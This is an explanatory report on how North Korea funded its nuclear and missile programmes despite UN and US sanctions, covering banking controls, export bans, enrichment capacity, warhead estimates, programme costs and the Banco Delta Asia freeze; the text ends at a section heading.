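# How North Korea paid for nuclear weapons under sanctions, and what this suggests about financing AI development in isolation

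## The sanctions on North Korea and how they are meant to work

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. The Council unanimously adopted eight more rounds by the end of 2017, by which time it had banned most of what the country sold abroad and much of what it bought. The United States added penalties for foreign banks that dealt with North Korea. The country's nuclear arsenal kept growing, and so did its thefts. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* (2025) reproduces a statement in which eleven governments estimate that North Korea has stolen or fraudulently obtained billions of dollars. In October 2026 hackers stole $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which the FBI blames on a North Korean group.

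The sanctions on North Korea had several parts, each with a different purpose. Which part failed partly determines whether a state under similar sanctions could pay for frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems of its day, the way North Korea paid for nuclear weapons.

### Goods, money and bargaining

Sanctions can stop a weapons programme by keeping goods from it, by keeping money from it, or by making the leadership bargain it away.

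Export controls restrict the supply of particular equipment or technology, whoever pays for it. For North Korea they include a "catch-all" rule, under which a state must block any item, listed or not, that it judges could help the nuclear or missile programmes. If the controls work, there should be signs of shortage, such as tests delayed for lack of a component, engineers using worse parts, or smugglers paying far above the market price. If a programme starts making its own equipment, that is evidence that the controls no longer constrain it, even if they delayed it by years.

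The case for cutting off North Korea's money rests on the premise that income from coal, textiles, seafood and workers abroad contributes to its weapons programmes. The Security Council wrote this premise into its last sanctions resolution, which the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017) reproduces in full. Financial sanctions are legal bans on banking, payments or investment with a named person, firm or state, and include asset freezes. Trade bans are meant to stop the country from earning foreign currency in the first place. A fall in trade is weak evidence that either measure has worked, because a government can protect its weapons budget and let households take the loss. Cuts or delays in the weapons programmes would be better evidence. A turn to riskier ways of earning, such as theft, is ambiguous, since it suggests both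 that the sanctions hurt and that they left a way round. Foreign currency also covers only part of the programmes' costs, because the state can pay its own scientists and builders in won, or in food and housing.

The Security Council paired the threat of sanctions with an offer to bargain, saying it would suspend or lift the measures if North Korea complied. Samantha Power, then the American ambassador, argued in March 2016 that pressure could bring North Korea back to serious talks, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016). China's envoy disagreed in December 2017, saying two decades had shown that dialogue produced results and confrontation led to setbacks. A North Korean request for relief from particular sanctions, made soon after the pressure rose and with a real concession attached, would suggest that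 the pressure was working. North Korea publicly rules this out. Its vice foreign minister told the General Assembly in 2025 that giving up its nuclear weapons would amount to surrendering sovereignty, according to UN News' *Denuclearization 'tantamount' to surrendering sovereignty* (2025). This statement is not conclusive, because a government preparing to bargain also has reason to deny feeling pressure.

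### The nine UN resolutions

The table draws on the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on North Korea* and the United Nations' list of measures in force. "Dual-use" goods have civilian and military uses. An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile.

| Resolution | Adopted | Trigger | Main additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; asset freezes for listed entities |
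| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Ban on almost all arms trade; powers to inspect cargo; a call to refuse new loans |
| 2087 | January 2013 | Satellite launch | More listed names; clearer powers to seize and destroy cargo |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Curbs on bulk cash and banking ties; more dual-use goods |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test, satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo; bans on exports of gold, titanium, vanadium and rare earths, and of coal and iron with exemptions; no correspondent accounts for North Korean banks |
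| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Annual cap on coal exports; bans on copper, nickel, silver, zinc and statues; no financial support for trade |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Two ICBM tests | Full bans on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports; no new joint ventures; no additional workers abroad |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; refined oil capped at 2 million barrels a year; crude oil frozen at its existing level; closure of joint ventures |
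| 2397 | December 2017 | ICBM launch | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year and crude at 4 million; bans on food and machinery exports and on imports of industrial machinery, vehicles and metals; all workers home within 24 months |

Until 2013, Security Council sanctions mostly targeted the weapons programme itself, including its parts, its arms sales, and the people and firms behind it. In 2016, the Council began targeting the economy that paid for the programme. *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*, by the lawyers Rathbone and Jeydel, describes Resolution 2321 as the first UN effort to block North Korea's trade in its major cash commodities. It adds that the measures up to September 2017 were reportedly designed to cut off about 90% of the country's 2016 exports.

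The banking rules became just as detailed. States had to close North Korean bank branches on their soil, close their own banks' offices in North Korea, and expel anyone working for a North Korean bank. They also had to limit each North Korean embassy, and each of its diplomats, to one bank account.

### American sanctions and the dollar

American sanctions on North Korea come from Congress, presidential orders and the duty to carry out the UN resolutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea* (2020). The North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act of 2016 required the president to sanction anyone who knowingly took part in certain dealings, such as supplying the weapons programmes. Executive Order 13810, which President Trump signed in September 2017, went much further by allowing secondary sanctions on almost anyone in the world who traded with North Korea.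 Secondary sanctions penalise third parties, such as foreign banks, for dealing with a sanctioned target. Rathbone and Jeydel call the order's secondary sanctions the broadest the United States had ever issued, exceeding even those on Iran.

Their force comes from the way dollars move between countries. Suppose a textile mill in Vietnam owes a cotton grower in Brazil $1 million.

1. The mill instructs its bank in Hanoi, which takes the money from the mill's account. The Hanoi bank has no account at the American central bank. It keeps its dollars in an account at a large bank in New York, its correspondent.
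2. The Hanoi bank sends the New York bank a payment message, usually over the SWIFT network, naming the payer and the payee. SWIFT carries the message and moves no money.
3. The New York bank deducts $1 million from the Hanoi bank's account. It passes the sum, through the Federal Reserve's payment system or a private clearing house, to the New York bank where the grower's Brazilian bank keeps its own dollars.
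4. That second New York bank credits the Brazilian bank, which credits the grower.

Neither company has any business in the United States, but the payment passed through two banks that are subject to American law. If either company had been on the sanctions list, those banks would have had to freeze the money or refuse it.

Banks screen payment messages for sanctioned names, but a North Korean buyer can keep its name out of the message by using a front company. So the 2017 order put pressure on foreign banks. The law firm Skadden's *US Dramatically Increases Sanctions on North Korea* (2017) explains that the Treasury can close or restrict a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the United States if the bank knowingly handles a significant transaction connected with North Korean trade. The Treasury can also freeze the bank's American assets. A bank that loses its correspondent accounts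 can no longer make ordinary dollar payments for any of its customers. The fees from one North Korean client are trivial compared with that loss, so a prudent bank drops the client, including any business in yuan or euros that would never have passed through New York. The United States can therefore shut a country out of banks over which it has no direct authority.

The Treasury first used the order on 26 September 2017, when it listed eight banks and 26 representatives of North Korean banks in China, Russia, Libya and the United Arab Emirates, according to Conventus Law (2017). Congress later removed some of the Treasury's discretion by adding a section to the 2016 act. The Treasury must now penalise foreign banks that have knowingly provided significant services to listed persons since April 2020, according to a Treasury notice on GovInfo.

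The threat is weaker against a bank that does no dollar business, since it has little to lose. It is also hard to carry out against a very large bank, because the damage would spread to American trade and banks. And a government that wants to help North Korea can let it make payments in another currency. Since 2023 Russia has unfrozen North Korean assets in its banks and let North Korean institutions make payments through rouble accounts, as the Polish research institute PISM's *Strategic Opportunism* (2026) describes.

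Cryptocurrency is designed to move without the New York banks. Transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a public record that many computers hold in identical copies, so no bank has to approve them. A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret keys to a set of tokens, and anyone who obtains the keys can move the tokens. An exchange is a company that swaps tokens for one another or for ordinary money. It usually keeps its customers' keys, which puts very large sums in one place. A stablecoin is a token tied to a currency such as the dollar, and its issuer can often freeze it. A mixer pools many users' tokens and pays them out again, which makes it hard to match deposits with withdrawals. A thief can therefore send large sums abroad without a correspondent bank, although anyone can see the transfers on the blockchain. The thief still needs banks to pay a supplier who wants dollars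 or yuan.

### Who enforces the sanctions and who reports on them

Each member state has to write the resolutions into its own law and apply them in its own ports and banks, because the United Nations has no customs officers or bank examiners. The 1718 Committee, made up of all fifteen Security Council members, keeps the list of sanctioned names and decides whether to grant exemptions. It acts by consensus, so any member can block a new listing.

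From 2009 the committee also had a Panel of Experts, with seven members at first and later eight, which investigated and reported on breaches and recommended ways to close the gaps. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal while China abstained, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea* recounts, and the mandate lapsed on 30 April. The sanctions stayed in force because they have no expiry date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The committee still operates, and it amended an entry on its sanctions list on 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

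In October 2024, eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team has reported on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, its hacking and IT workers, and most recently its labourers abroad, in *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). It relies on information from its member governments and on open sources. Before publishing the labour report, it notified 35 countries and gave them the chance to respond.

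North Korea's foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, called the MSMT "utterly unlawful and illegitimate" and a denial of the UN Charter, according to The News International's *North Korea calls new sanctions monitoring team 'unlawful'*. In September 2026 the state news agency carried a statement dismissing it as a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). The complaint has some merit, because the Council never gave the MSMT a mandate and no state has a duty to answer its questions. All its members also favour strict enforcement, whereas the old Panel included Chinese and Russian experts, which is a reason to look for a second source for the MSMT's figures. These objections do not affect the legality of the sanctions, which rest on resolutions that China and Russia voted for. The MSMT adds no obligations to them.

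### Maximal on paper

Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, called the November 2016 measures "the toughest and most comprehensive sanctions regime ever" (UNHCR, *Security Council strengthens measures against DPRK's nuclear, ballistic missile activities*, 2016). Three harsher rounds followed, and by the end of 2017 the bans covered nearly everything North Korea had to sell and nearly every link to foreign banks. They still fell short of a full embargo, because the country could buy oil up to the caps, import food and keep its embassies.

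In late 2017, Rathbone and Jeydel saw only a few steps left to take, including a complete oil ban and the return of all workers abroad. They thought any one of these might leave the regime unable to sustain itself. The Council ordered the workers home before the end of that year, and the regime has survived, but this was not a fair test of the prediction because the two main host countries did not fully comply. The MSMT estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 North Korean workers are in China, and that 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia at the end of 2025, six years after the deadline for their return.

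China always had the largest part in enforcement, since it still accounted for about 98% of North Korea's foreign trade in 2024, according to PISM. The Congressional Research Service's *Why Did March 2016 U.N. Sanctions Not Curb China's Imports of Coal* describes how Resolution 2270 restricted the coal trade but, at China's insistence, exempted purchases "exclusively for livelihood purposes". Chinese customs did not define the phrase and accepted a simple letter from the importer as proof. Between April and November 2016, China bought 6.5% more North Korean coal by volume than in the same months of 2015. The Security Council then replaced the open-ended exemption with a cap of 7.5 million tonnes or about $400 million a year, whichever was lower, and had the monthly totals published online. Besides its commercial interests, China was reluctant because its officials doubted that economic pressure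 would make North Korea disarm and, the Congressional Research Service adds, likely feared that too much pressure would bring the government down.

Russia's role grew later. PISM cites an estimate by the Open Source Centre, a research group, that Russia delivered nearly 1.17 million barrels of oil between March and November 2024, more than twice the UN's annual cap for all countries combined. In June 2026 a Seoul human rights group reported that banned coal exports had also rebounded, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026).

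In Resolution 2397, the Council promised to cut North Korea's oil further if it tested another nuclear weapon or ICBM. North Korea launched a series of ICBMs in 2022. The United States proposed new sanctions in response that May, but China and Russia vetoed them (Jamaica Observer, *North Korea's ambassador blames US for regional tensions in a rare appearance*, 2023). The Council has not tightened the oil caps since December 2017.

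## The nuclear and missile programme since 2006: what was built and what it cost

When the Security Council last tightened the sanctions, in December 2017, North Korea had tested six nuclear devices and, a month earlier, a missile with enough range to reach Washington. It has not tested a nuclear device since, but it has kept making material for more at a rising rate and has added long-range missiles that it can launch at shorter notice. Published estimates put the cost at a few billion dollars over several decades, which is little even for a country this poor.

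### Plutonium and enriched uranium

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and North Korea began with plutonium. Its reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, started up in 1986. The reactor runs on natural uranium, which the country mines itself, so it needs no foreign fuel. As it runs, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers then dissolve the spent fuel at a nearby plant and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The reactor makes only roughly 6 kg of plutonium in a good year, about enough for one bomb, and it gives off heat and steam that satellites can detect.

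Agreements with the United States and others kept the reactor shut from 1994 to 2002 and again from 2007. In June 2008 North Korea reportedly declared a stock of 37 kg of plutonium, according to an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). North Korea later extracted more and used some in tests, and the appendix puts the stock at about 40 kg at the start of 2025. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that North Korea reprocessed another load of fuel between January and September 2025, according to Financial News (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that this yielded 4 to 6 kg.

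Uranium offered a faster way to expand the arsenal. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so engineers connect many of them in groups called cascades. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% U-235, and weapons usually use about 90%. A centrifuge hall is easier to hide than a reactor, and adding machines raises its output. In November 2010 North Korea showed one at Yongbyon to visiting Americans, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who saw about 2,000 centrifuges.

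### Six nuclear tests

Outsiders estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its seismic magnitude. A common rule for hard rock is m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. The table applies this rule to the US Geological Survey's published magnitudes. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

| Test | Magnitude | Yield by the rule (kilotons) | North Korea's description |
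| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2006 | 4.3 | 0.6 | Nuclear test |
| May 2009 | 4.7 | 2 | More powerful device |
| February 2013 | 5.1 | 7 | Smaller and lighter device |
| January 2016 | 5.1 | 7 | Hydrogen bomb |
| September 2016 | 5.3 | 14 | Standardised missile warhead |
| September 2017 | 6.3 | 290 | Hydrogen bomb for an ICBM |

These yields are rough. Seismologists derived the rule from Soviet tests in Kazakhstan, where the rock and test depths differed from those at the North Korean site. An error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the yield by about a third. The test-ban treaty organisation's monitoring network measured the last test at magnitude 6.1, which would mean about 160 kilotons, while South Korea's first estimate was 50 kilotons.

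Yields still clearly increased over the six tests. The first device largely failed, the next four ranged from a fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield to about the same size, and the last was several times larger than the Hiroshima bomb. The January 2016 explosion was too small to have been a working two-stage hydrogen bomb. The 2017 explosion was large enough to have been one, but seismic data alone cannot confirm the design.

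### Missiles

North Korea first tested intercontinental missiles in July 2017 and tested a larger one, the Hwasong-15, that November. All flew almost straight up and came down in the sea near Japan. Engineers can calculate a missile's full range from such a flight, but the warhead re-enters the atmosphere more steeply than it would on a real trajectory, so the tests did not show that a warhead would survive re-entry at full range. Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that North Korea has produced an operational nuclear warhead for an intercontinental missile.

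The 2017 missiles burn liquid fuel, as does the Hwasong-17, a larger model that North Korea first displayed in 2020. Crews normally have to load the fuel before launch, which takes time and requires support vehicles. A solid-fuel missile leaves the factory with its fuel inside, so crews can store it in a tunnel and launch it soon after bringing it out. North Korea had shorter-range solid-fuel missiles by 2017 and followed them with two intercontinental ones, the Hwasong-18 in 2023 and the Hwasong-19 in 2024. It showed a third, the Hwasong-20, at a parade, along with a short-range missile carrying a manoeuvrable glide vehicle, according to the Arms Control Association's *North and South Korea Invest in New Missiles*.

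Much of the new work in 2026 was on shorter-range missiles. In March, North Korea test-launched a cruise missile from its destroyer Choe Hyon. In May it revealed another cruise missile, with a range of 100 km, and in June it announced a plan to raise its production capacity for ballistic and cruise missiles 2.5 times over five years. Van Diepen (2026), in *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles*, expects most of these missiles to carry conventional warheads. North Korea is also trying to put several warheads on one missile, which would increase its need for nuclear material.

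### What the enrichment plants can make

On 3 June 2026 Kim Jong Un toured what state media called a newly inaugurated factory for nuclear materials. He claimed there that capacity to produce weapons-grade material had "more than doubled" between 2021 and 2025, though output can lag well behind capacity.

Outside evidence broadly supports this claim. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it compared the state media photographs with satellite images taken during the construction of a two-storey building at Yongbyon. In its report of 28 August, the agency concluded that both show the site's second enrichment plant, which has room for up to 28 cascades, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA exposes secret new Pyonyang's uranium plant built to boost warheads*. Van Diepen notes that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, had already calculated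 in 2025 that, with this building, the increase would be more than a doubling. Satellite images had also independently shown generators and cooling units at the building by April, which helps because photographs from a government that wants to look strong deserve some suspicion.

One expert whom Van Diepen cites counts about 4,600 centrifuges in the photographs. Another estimates that they could produce 100 to 200 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kg per weapon, so:

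- 100 kg ÷ 25 kg = 4 weapons a year
- 200 kg ÷ 25 kg = 8 weapons a year

A cross-check supports the lower half of that range, unless the machines have improved. Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 200 separative work units (SWU), the industry's measure of enrichment effort. North Korean hosts told Hecker's group in 2010 that their 2,000 centrifuges provided 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 each. At that rate, 4,600 machines would provide 18,400 SWU a year, enough for 92 kg, or just under four weapons. Making 200 kg a year would take 40,000 SWU, or nearly 9 per machine. That is possible after 16 years of development, but it can't be confirmed from photographs of the outside of a centrifuge.

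The SIPRI appendix puts the original Yongbyon plant's capacity at 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, enough for 40 to 80 kg of highly enriched uranium, or roughly two to three weapons. Together, the two plants could support about six to eleven weapons a year if they ran continuously and produced only weapons material. Some of their output may go to the experimental light-water reactor at Yongbyon, which uses low-enriched fuel.

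The capacity of North Korea's other enrichment sites is much harder to estimate. An annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, apparently began operating in January 2026, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists a third location at Kusong. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that South Korea's unification minister counted four working enrichment plants in 2025. President Lee Jae Myung said North Korea was building the capacity to make 10 to 20 bombs a year, in a speech reported by Energy Daily's *N.Korea could produce 10-20 nukes per year* (2025). The two Yongbyon plants alone might reach the bottom of that range. Reaching the top would require high output from Kangson and Kusong, or weapons that use much less than 25 kg each.

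Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board on 18 November that North Korea had begun another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. The extension's effect on output is unknown. Grossi had said in April that any increase in enrichment at Yongbyon was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

A week after the November statement, state media showed Kim inspecting warhead designs (Zwirko, 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*). On 3 December, satellite analysis showed that work had begun on a large building beside the main reactor (Zwirko, 2026, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*). Zwirko thinks the building is probably connected with Kim's call for more nuclear material. Its location hints at a link to plutonium,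 but it is too early in construction to tell.

### Why the warhead counts differ

In August 2026 President Trump said that North Korea had 57 nuclear weapons. The next day South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told lawmakers that the number was generally believed to be 80 to 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 60 as of January 2026. An analyst at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a South Korean government think tank, gave a higher estimate of 127 to 150 in November 2025, Asia Economy (2025) reported.

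The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The figure of 60 is for warheads North Korea has probably assembled. Kristensen and Korda also think it has material for at least 90, which falls within Ahn's range. The KIDA analyst, Lee Sang-kyu, worked from production rates and recent expansion of the plants, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025). That makes the result closer to a count of what North Korea could have built. SIPRI also considers the missiles that outsiders can observe, since a country has less reason to assemble warheads it cannot deliver.

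Nobody outside North Korea knows how much uranium it has enriched, and this uncertainty affects warhead estimates more than the definitions do. The SIPRI appendix puts the stock at 330 to 1,860 kg at the start of 2025, enough for 13 to 74 weapons at 25 kg each. Plutonium estimates differ too, but the effect is small. According to Yang's *Why Is North Korea's Nuclear Warhead Count Only Estimated?*, South Korea's defence ministry has estimated the North's plutonium stock at about 70 kg, enough for 12 to 14 warheads at 5 to 6 kg each. SIPRI's estimate of 40 kg would be enough for seven or eight.

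Warhead design is the remaining uncertainty. A given stock of uranium makes more weapons if each weapon uses less of it or combines it with plutonium, and fewer if the weapons are thermonuclear. By varying these assumptions, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that North Korea had 35 to 65 weapons at the end of 2022, according to Asia Economy's *US Nuclear Research Institute Estimates North Korea Has About 45 Nuclear Weapons*. Lee's count includes 115 to 131 uranium warheads. Even the largest stock in the SIPRI appendix would provide only 14 to 16 kg for each, so Lee's estimate requires either designs that use little uranium or a larger stock than most analysts estimate.

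Sixty is therefore a reasonable estimate of finished weapons, and 120 is a plausible upper figure for how many the material could make. Older forecasts are a reason for caution about the higher number. *DPRK nuclear weapons capability*, by RECNA, a research centre at Nagasaki University, reports that in 2019 the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, expected 30 to 100 warheads by 2020. RECNA's own estimate for April 2019 was 20 to 30.

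### What came from abroad

North Korea's nuclear programme drew on foreign help and public designs. The Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor, which began operating at Yongbyon in 1965, and trained North Korean scientists at its nuclear institute in Dubna. The later plutonium reactor follows a publicly available British design from the 1950s. The crucial help with enrichment came from Pakistan. Pervez Musharraf, then its president, wrote in a 2006 memoir that the engineer A. Q. Khan had given North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. North Korea could copy these machines, though there were far too few of them to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

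Copying the centrifuges required materials that North Korea struggled to make. In 2003, authorities intercepted 22 tonnes of high-strength aluminium tubes on their way from Germany, which investigators believed were for centrifuges. The missile programme also grew through copying, starting with Soviet-designed Scuds that North Korea obtained from Egypt and took apart. Some of its largest missiles still travel on heavy trucks that a Chinese company sold as timber carriers.

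North Korea now does much of this work itself. It mines and refines its own uranium, evidently makes centrifuges by the thousand, machines missile bodies and casts large solid-fuel motors. Some analysts thought the liquid-fuel engine in the 2017 missiles was a Soviet design that must have come through Russia or Ukraine, while American intelligence officials believed that North Korea could build such engines itself. Russia may also have given technical help more recently.

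North Korea's missile programme still depends on foreign suppliers, most clearly for electronics. In 2024 Conflict Armament Research examined a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv and found more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them linked to American companies. Some were less than a year old when the missile was fired. Most were ordinary commercial parts, cheap and sold by distributors worldwide. Export controls had failed to keep them out of a weapon that the Security Council had banned for more than 17 years.

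The programme has needed foreign goods throughout, but in small quantities. It needs to acquire a centrifuge design only once, and a year's supply of missile electronics would fit in a few crates.

### What the programme cost

Most published figures for the nuclear programme come from South Korea. The Citizen's *North Korea spends billions on developing nukes as people starve* reports that the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) put the total at $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion over about 50 years, including the six tests. Of this, $600 million to $700 million went to the uranium refinery, the fuel and reprocessing plants, and the reactors, and another $200 million to $400 million went to centrifuges and an enrichment plant. That leaves $300 million to $500 million for everything else.

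KIDA also expected another nuclear test to cost $160 million. At that price, six tests would cost $960 million, about twice the amount left for tests in its total estimate. Either the earlier tests were much cheaper or KIDA used different methods for the two estimates.

A higher South Korean figure of $3.2 billion combines $1.5 billion for nuclear weapons and $1.7 billion for missiles, according to a 2016 wire report carried by Gephardt Daily. It is sometimes quoted as the cost of the bomb alone. The Japan Times' *Despite poverty sanctions North Korea nuclear program thrives with low cost labor* (2016), published the same month, gives it as the upper end of overall nuclear spending. These figures predate the tests of late 2016 and 2017, the intercontinental missiles and the new enrichment plants. In 2017 VOA warned readers to treat such numbers as guesses, and noted that one American attack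 submarine costs about $2.5 billion.

The campaign group ICAN instead estimated annual spending, which it put at $620 million for 2019. It started from a 2009 study that put defence spending at $8.77 billion, about 35% of national income, and a 2011 estimate that 6% of the defence budget went on nuclear weapons, according to Asia Economy's *ICAN "North Korea Estimated to Spend $620 Million on Nuclear Development"*. Six per cent of $8.77 billion is $526 million, so ICAN must also have assumed that the budget had grown. The method would miss any change in the nuclear share of the defence budget, which probably rose because North Korea spent the decade after 2009 building up its nuclear forces.

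Missile launches are easier to price, because outsiders can at least count them. For 2022, a record year, Daum's *North Korea spends money it needs for food on missiles* gives the South Korean military's launch counts and KIDA's unit costs. KIDA estimates that an intermediate-range missile costs two to three times as much as a short-range one.

| Type | Launches in 2022 | Cost each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
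| Short-range | About 50 | $3–5 million | $150–250 million |
| Intermediate-range | 5 | $6–15 million | $30–75 million |
| Intercontinental | 8 | $20–30 million | $160–240 million |
| All | About 63 | | $340–565 million |

KIDA argued that this money would have more than covered the $417 million needed to feed the population for a year, but its own unit costs support that claim only in the upper part of the range.

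Other estimates are close. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Unification* gives RAND's estimate for a short-range missile as $2 million to $3 million. Yang's *North Korea's missile launch cost estimated at 100 billion won* reports that RAND researcher Bruce Bennett priced the roughly 25 missiles North Korea fired in one day in November 2022 at $75 million, or $3 million each. This agreement is limited evidence of North Korea's actual costs, because all these analysts estimated what the parts would cost a foreign buyer, without seeing any North Korean invoices.

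North Korean statements are of little help in estimating the cost, because each figure was given to support an argument. A propaganda outlet, Ryugyong, claimed that the country's missiles cost less than a tenth of the foreign estimates, according to Asia Economy's Jang Hee-jun. It was responding to the charge that the government spends on weapons what it should spend on its people. Another North Korean report put a single satellite launch at $1.5 billion, about as much as KIDA's figure for the entire nuclear programme. That figure was meant to show that profits from the Kaesong industrial park, which North Korea ran with the South, could not have paid for the weapons, according to NK News' *N.Korea claims satellite launch cost $1.5 billion*.

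### Why it is cheap

ICAN's inputs imply a national income of about $25 billion ($8.77 billion ÷ 0.35), and later estimates of North Korea's GDP by South Korea's central bank are of the same order. Spread over 50 years, KIDA's nuclear total averages about 0.1% of that income a year. This understates recent spending, because so much of the building is new. ICAN's $620 million is about 2.5% of national income, and the 2022 launches cost between 1.4% and 2.3%. The two add up to less than 5%, even though the sum probably counts some missiles twice. The armed forces as a whole may take a third of national income.

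These percentages still mix two kinds of cost. A hypothetical programme with 10,000 engineers and technicians would cost $500 million a year in pay at $50,000 each, a typical salary in a rich country. It would cost $20 million if housing, rations and a small wage in won cost North Korea the equivalent of $2,000 per person. Soldiers can pour the concrete on similar terms. Experts cited by The Japan Times called the labour virtually free. State mines and power stations also supply the programme at whatever price the government sets.

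Even when the state pays nothing extra for labour and electricity, the programme takes them from other uses. The engineers could have been building tractors or power plants, and the electricity for thousands of centrifuges does not reach homes or factories. This lowers North Koreans' standard of living, and no estimate in dollars measures that loss well.

Financial sanctions affect the other part of the cost, the goods that the state must buy abroad. None of these estimates gives a separate figure for imports. Spending on them must be well below the totals, which also include the value of domestic work, and it probably goes mostly to centrifuge materials and missile electronics. The $6.36 billion Binance theft is about twice the highest South Korean estimate for the whole nuclear and missile programme up to 2016, though a thief cannot spend everything that is stolen.

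## The Banco Delta Asia freeze and the trade bans of 2016 and 2017

Because the weapons programme needs so little foreign currency, outsiders could cut off its funding only by blocking nearly all of North Korea's income or its access to banks. They came closest to doing this on two occasions. In September 2005 the US Treasury acted against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, and banks in many countries stopped serving North Koreans. In 2016 and 2017 the Security Council banned most of the country's exports, and recorded export earnings fell by about nine-tenths. Both times North Korea offered concessions in return for relief but kept working on its weapons.

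### A small bank in Macau

Banco Delta Asia was the fourth-smallest commercial bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own financial regulator. It had about 340 employees, equity of about $35 million and eight branches, one of them in a casino. North Korean state agencies and trading firms had banked there for more than 20 years.

The Treasury used Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets it declare a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" if it finds reasonable grounds. It can then choose among five special measures, from extra record-keeping to a ban on correspondent accounts in the United States. It doesn't need a conviction, and if the bank sues, the Treasury can show classified evidence to the judge in private. But a ban on accounts requires a formal regulation, which the Treasury must first publish as a proposal.

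The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) alleged in *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005) that North Korean clients paid Banco Delta Asia a fee for access with little oversight, and that senior bank officials knowingly accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars. FinCEN also cited studies that put North Korea's income from crime at roughly $500 million a year.

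Banco Delta Asia's customers withdrew more than $130 million in one day, according to SCMP's *The man who forced Pyongyang back to the table*. That was nearly four times the bank's equity. Macau's monetary authority took over the bank and froze 52 accounts with North Korean links, which held about $25 million.

The frozen sum was only about 5% of North Korea's alleged annual criminal income, and the country lost more when banks elsewhere pulled back. In December 2005 the Treasury warned that North Korea might look for new accounts, and its under secretary, Stuart Levey, repeated the warning in person in several countries. By April 2006 at least two dozen financial institutions had restricted or ended their North Korean business, according to *In the News*, a briefing by the National Committee on North Korea, an American non-profit. Levey told the Senate in *A Current Assessment of Money Laundering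 and Terrorist Financing Threats and Countermeasures* (2006) that people were describing a "ripple effect around the world".

The Treasury's action did not legally require any of these banks to drop a North Korean client. The ban covered only Banco Delta Asia's accounts in the United States, and it took effect on 18 April 2007, nineteen months after the accusation. FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2007) records the bank's report that many of its correspondents in North America, Europe and Asia had dropped it by then. Other bankers had seen an accusation alone set off a run. They could not easily tell a seafood exporter from a front company, so dropping both was safer.

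Legal traders therefore suffered too, and a Congressional Research Service (2006) report noted that banks were turning away even some legitimate ones. Nigel Cowie ran Daedong Credit Bank in Pyongyang, whose foreign customers had about $7 million frozen in Macau. In *Shutdown* (2006), he complained that the pressure drove crime underground and forced honest firms to use secretive methods that made them look suspicious. Cowie had a stake in the matter, but his argument is plausible, because a firm that loses its bank has to pay in cash or through someone else's account, as a smuggler would.

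### The nuclear test and the return of the money

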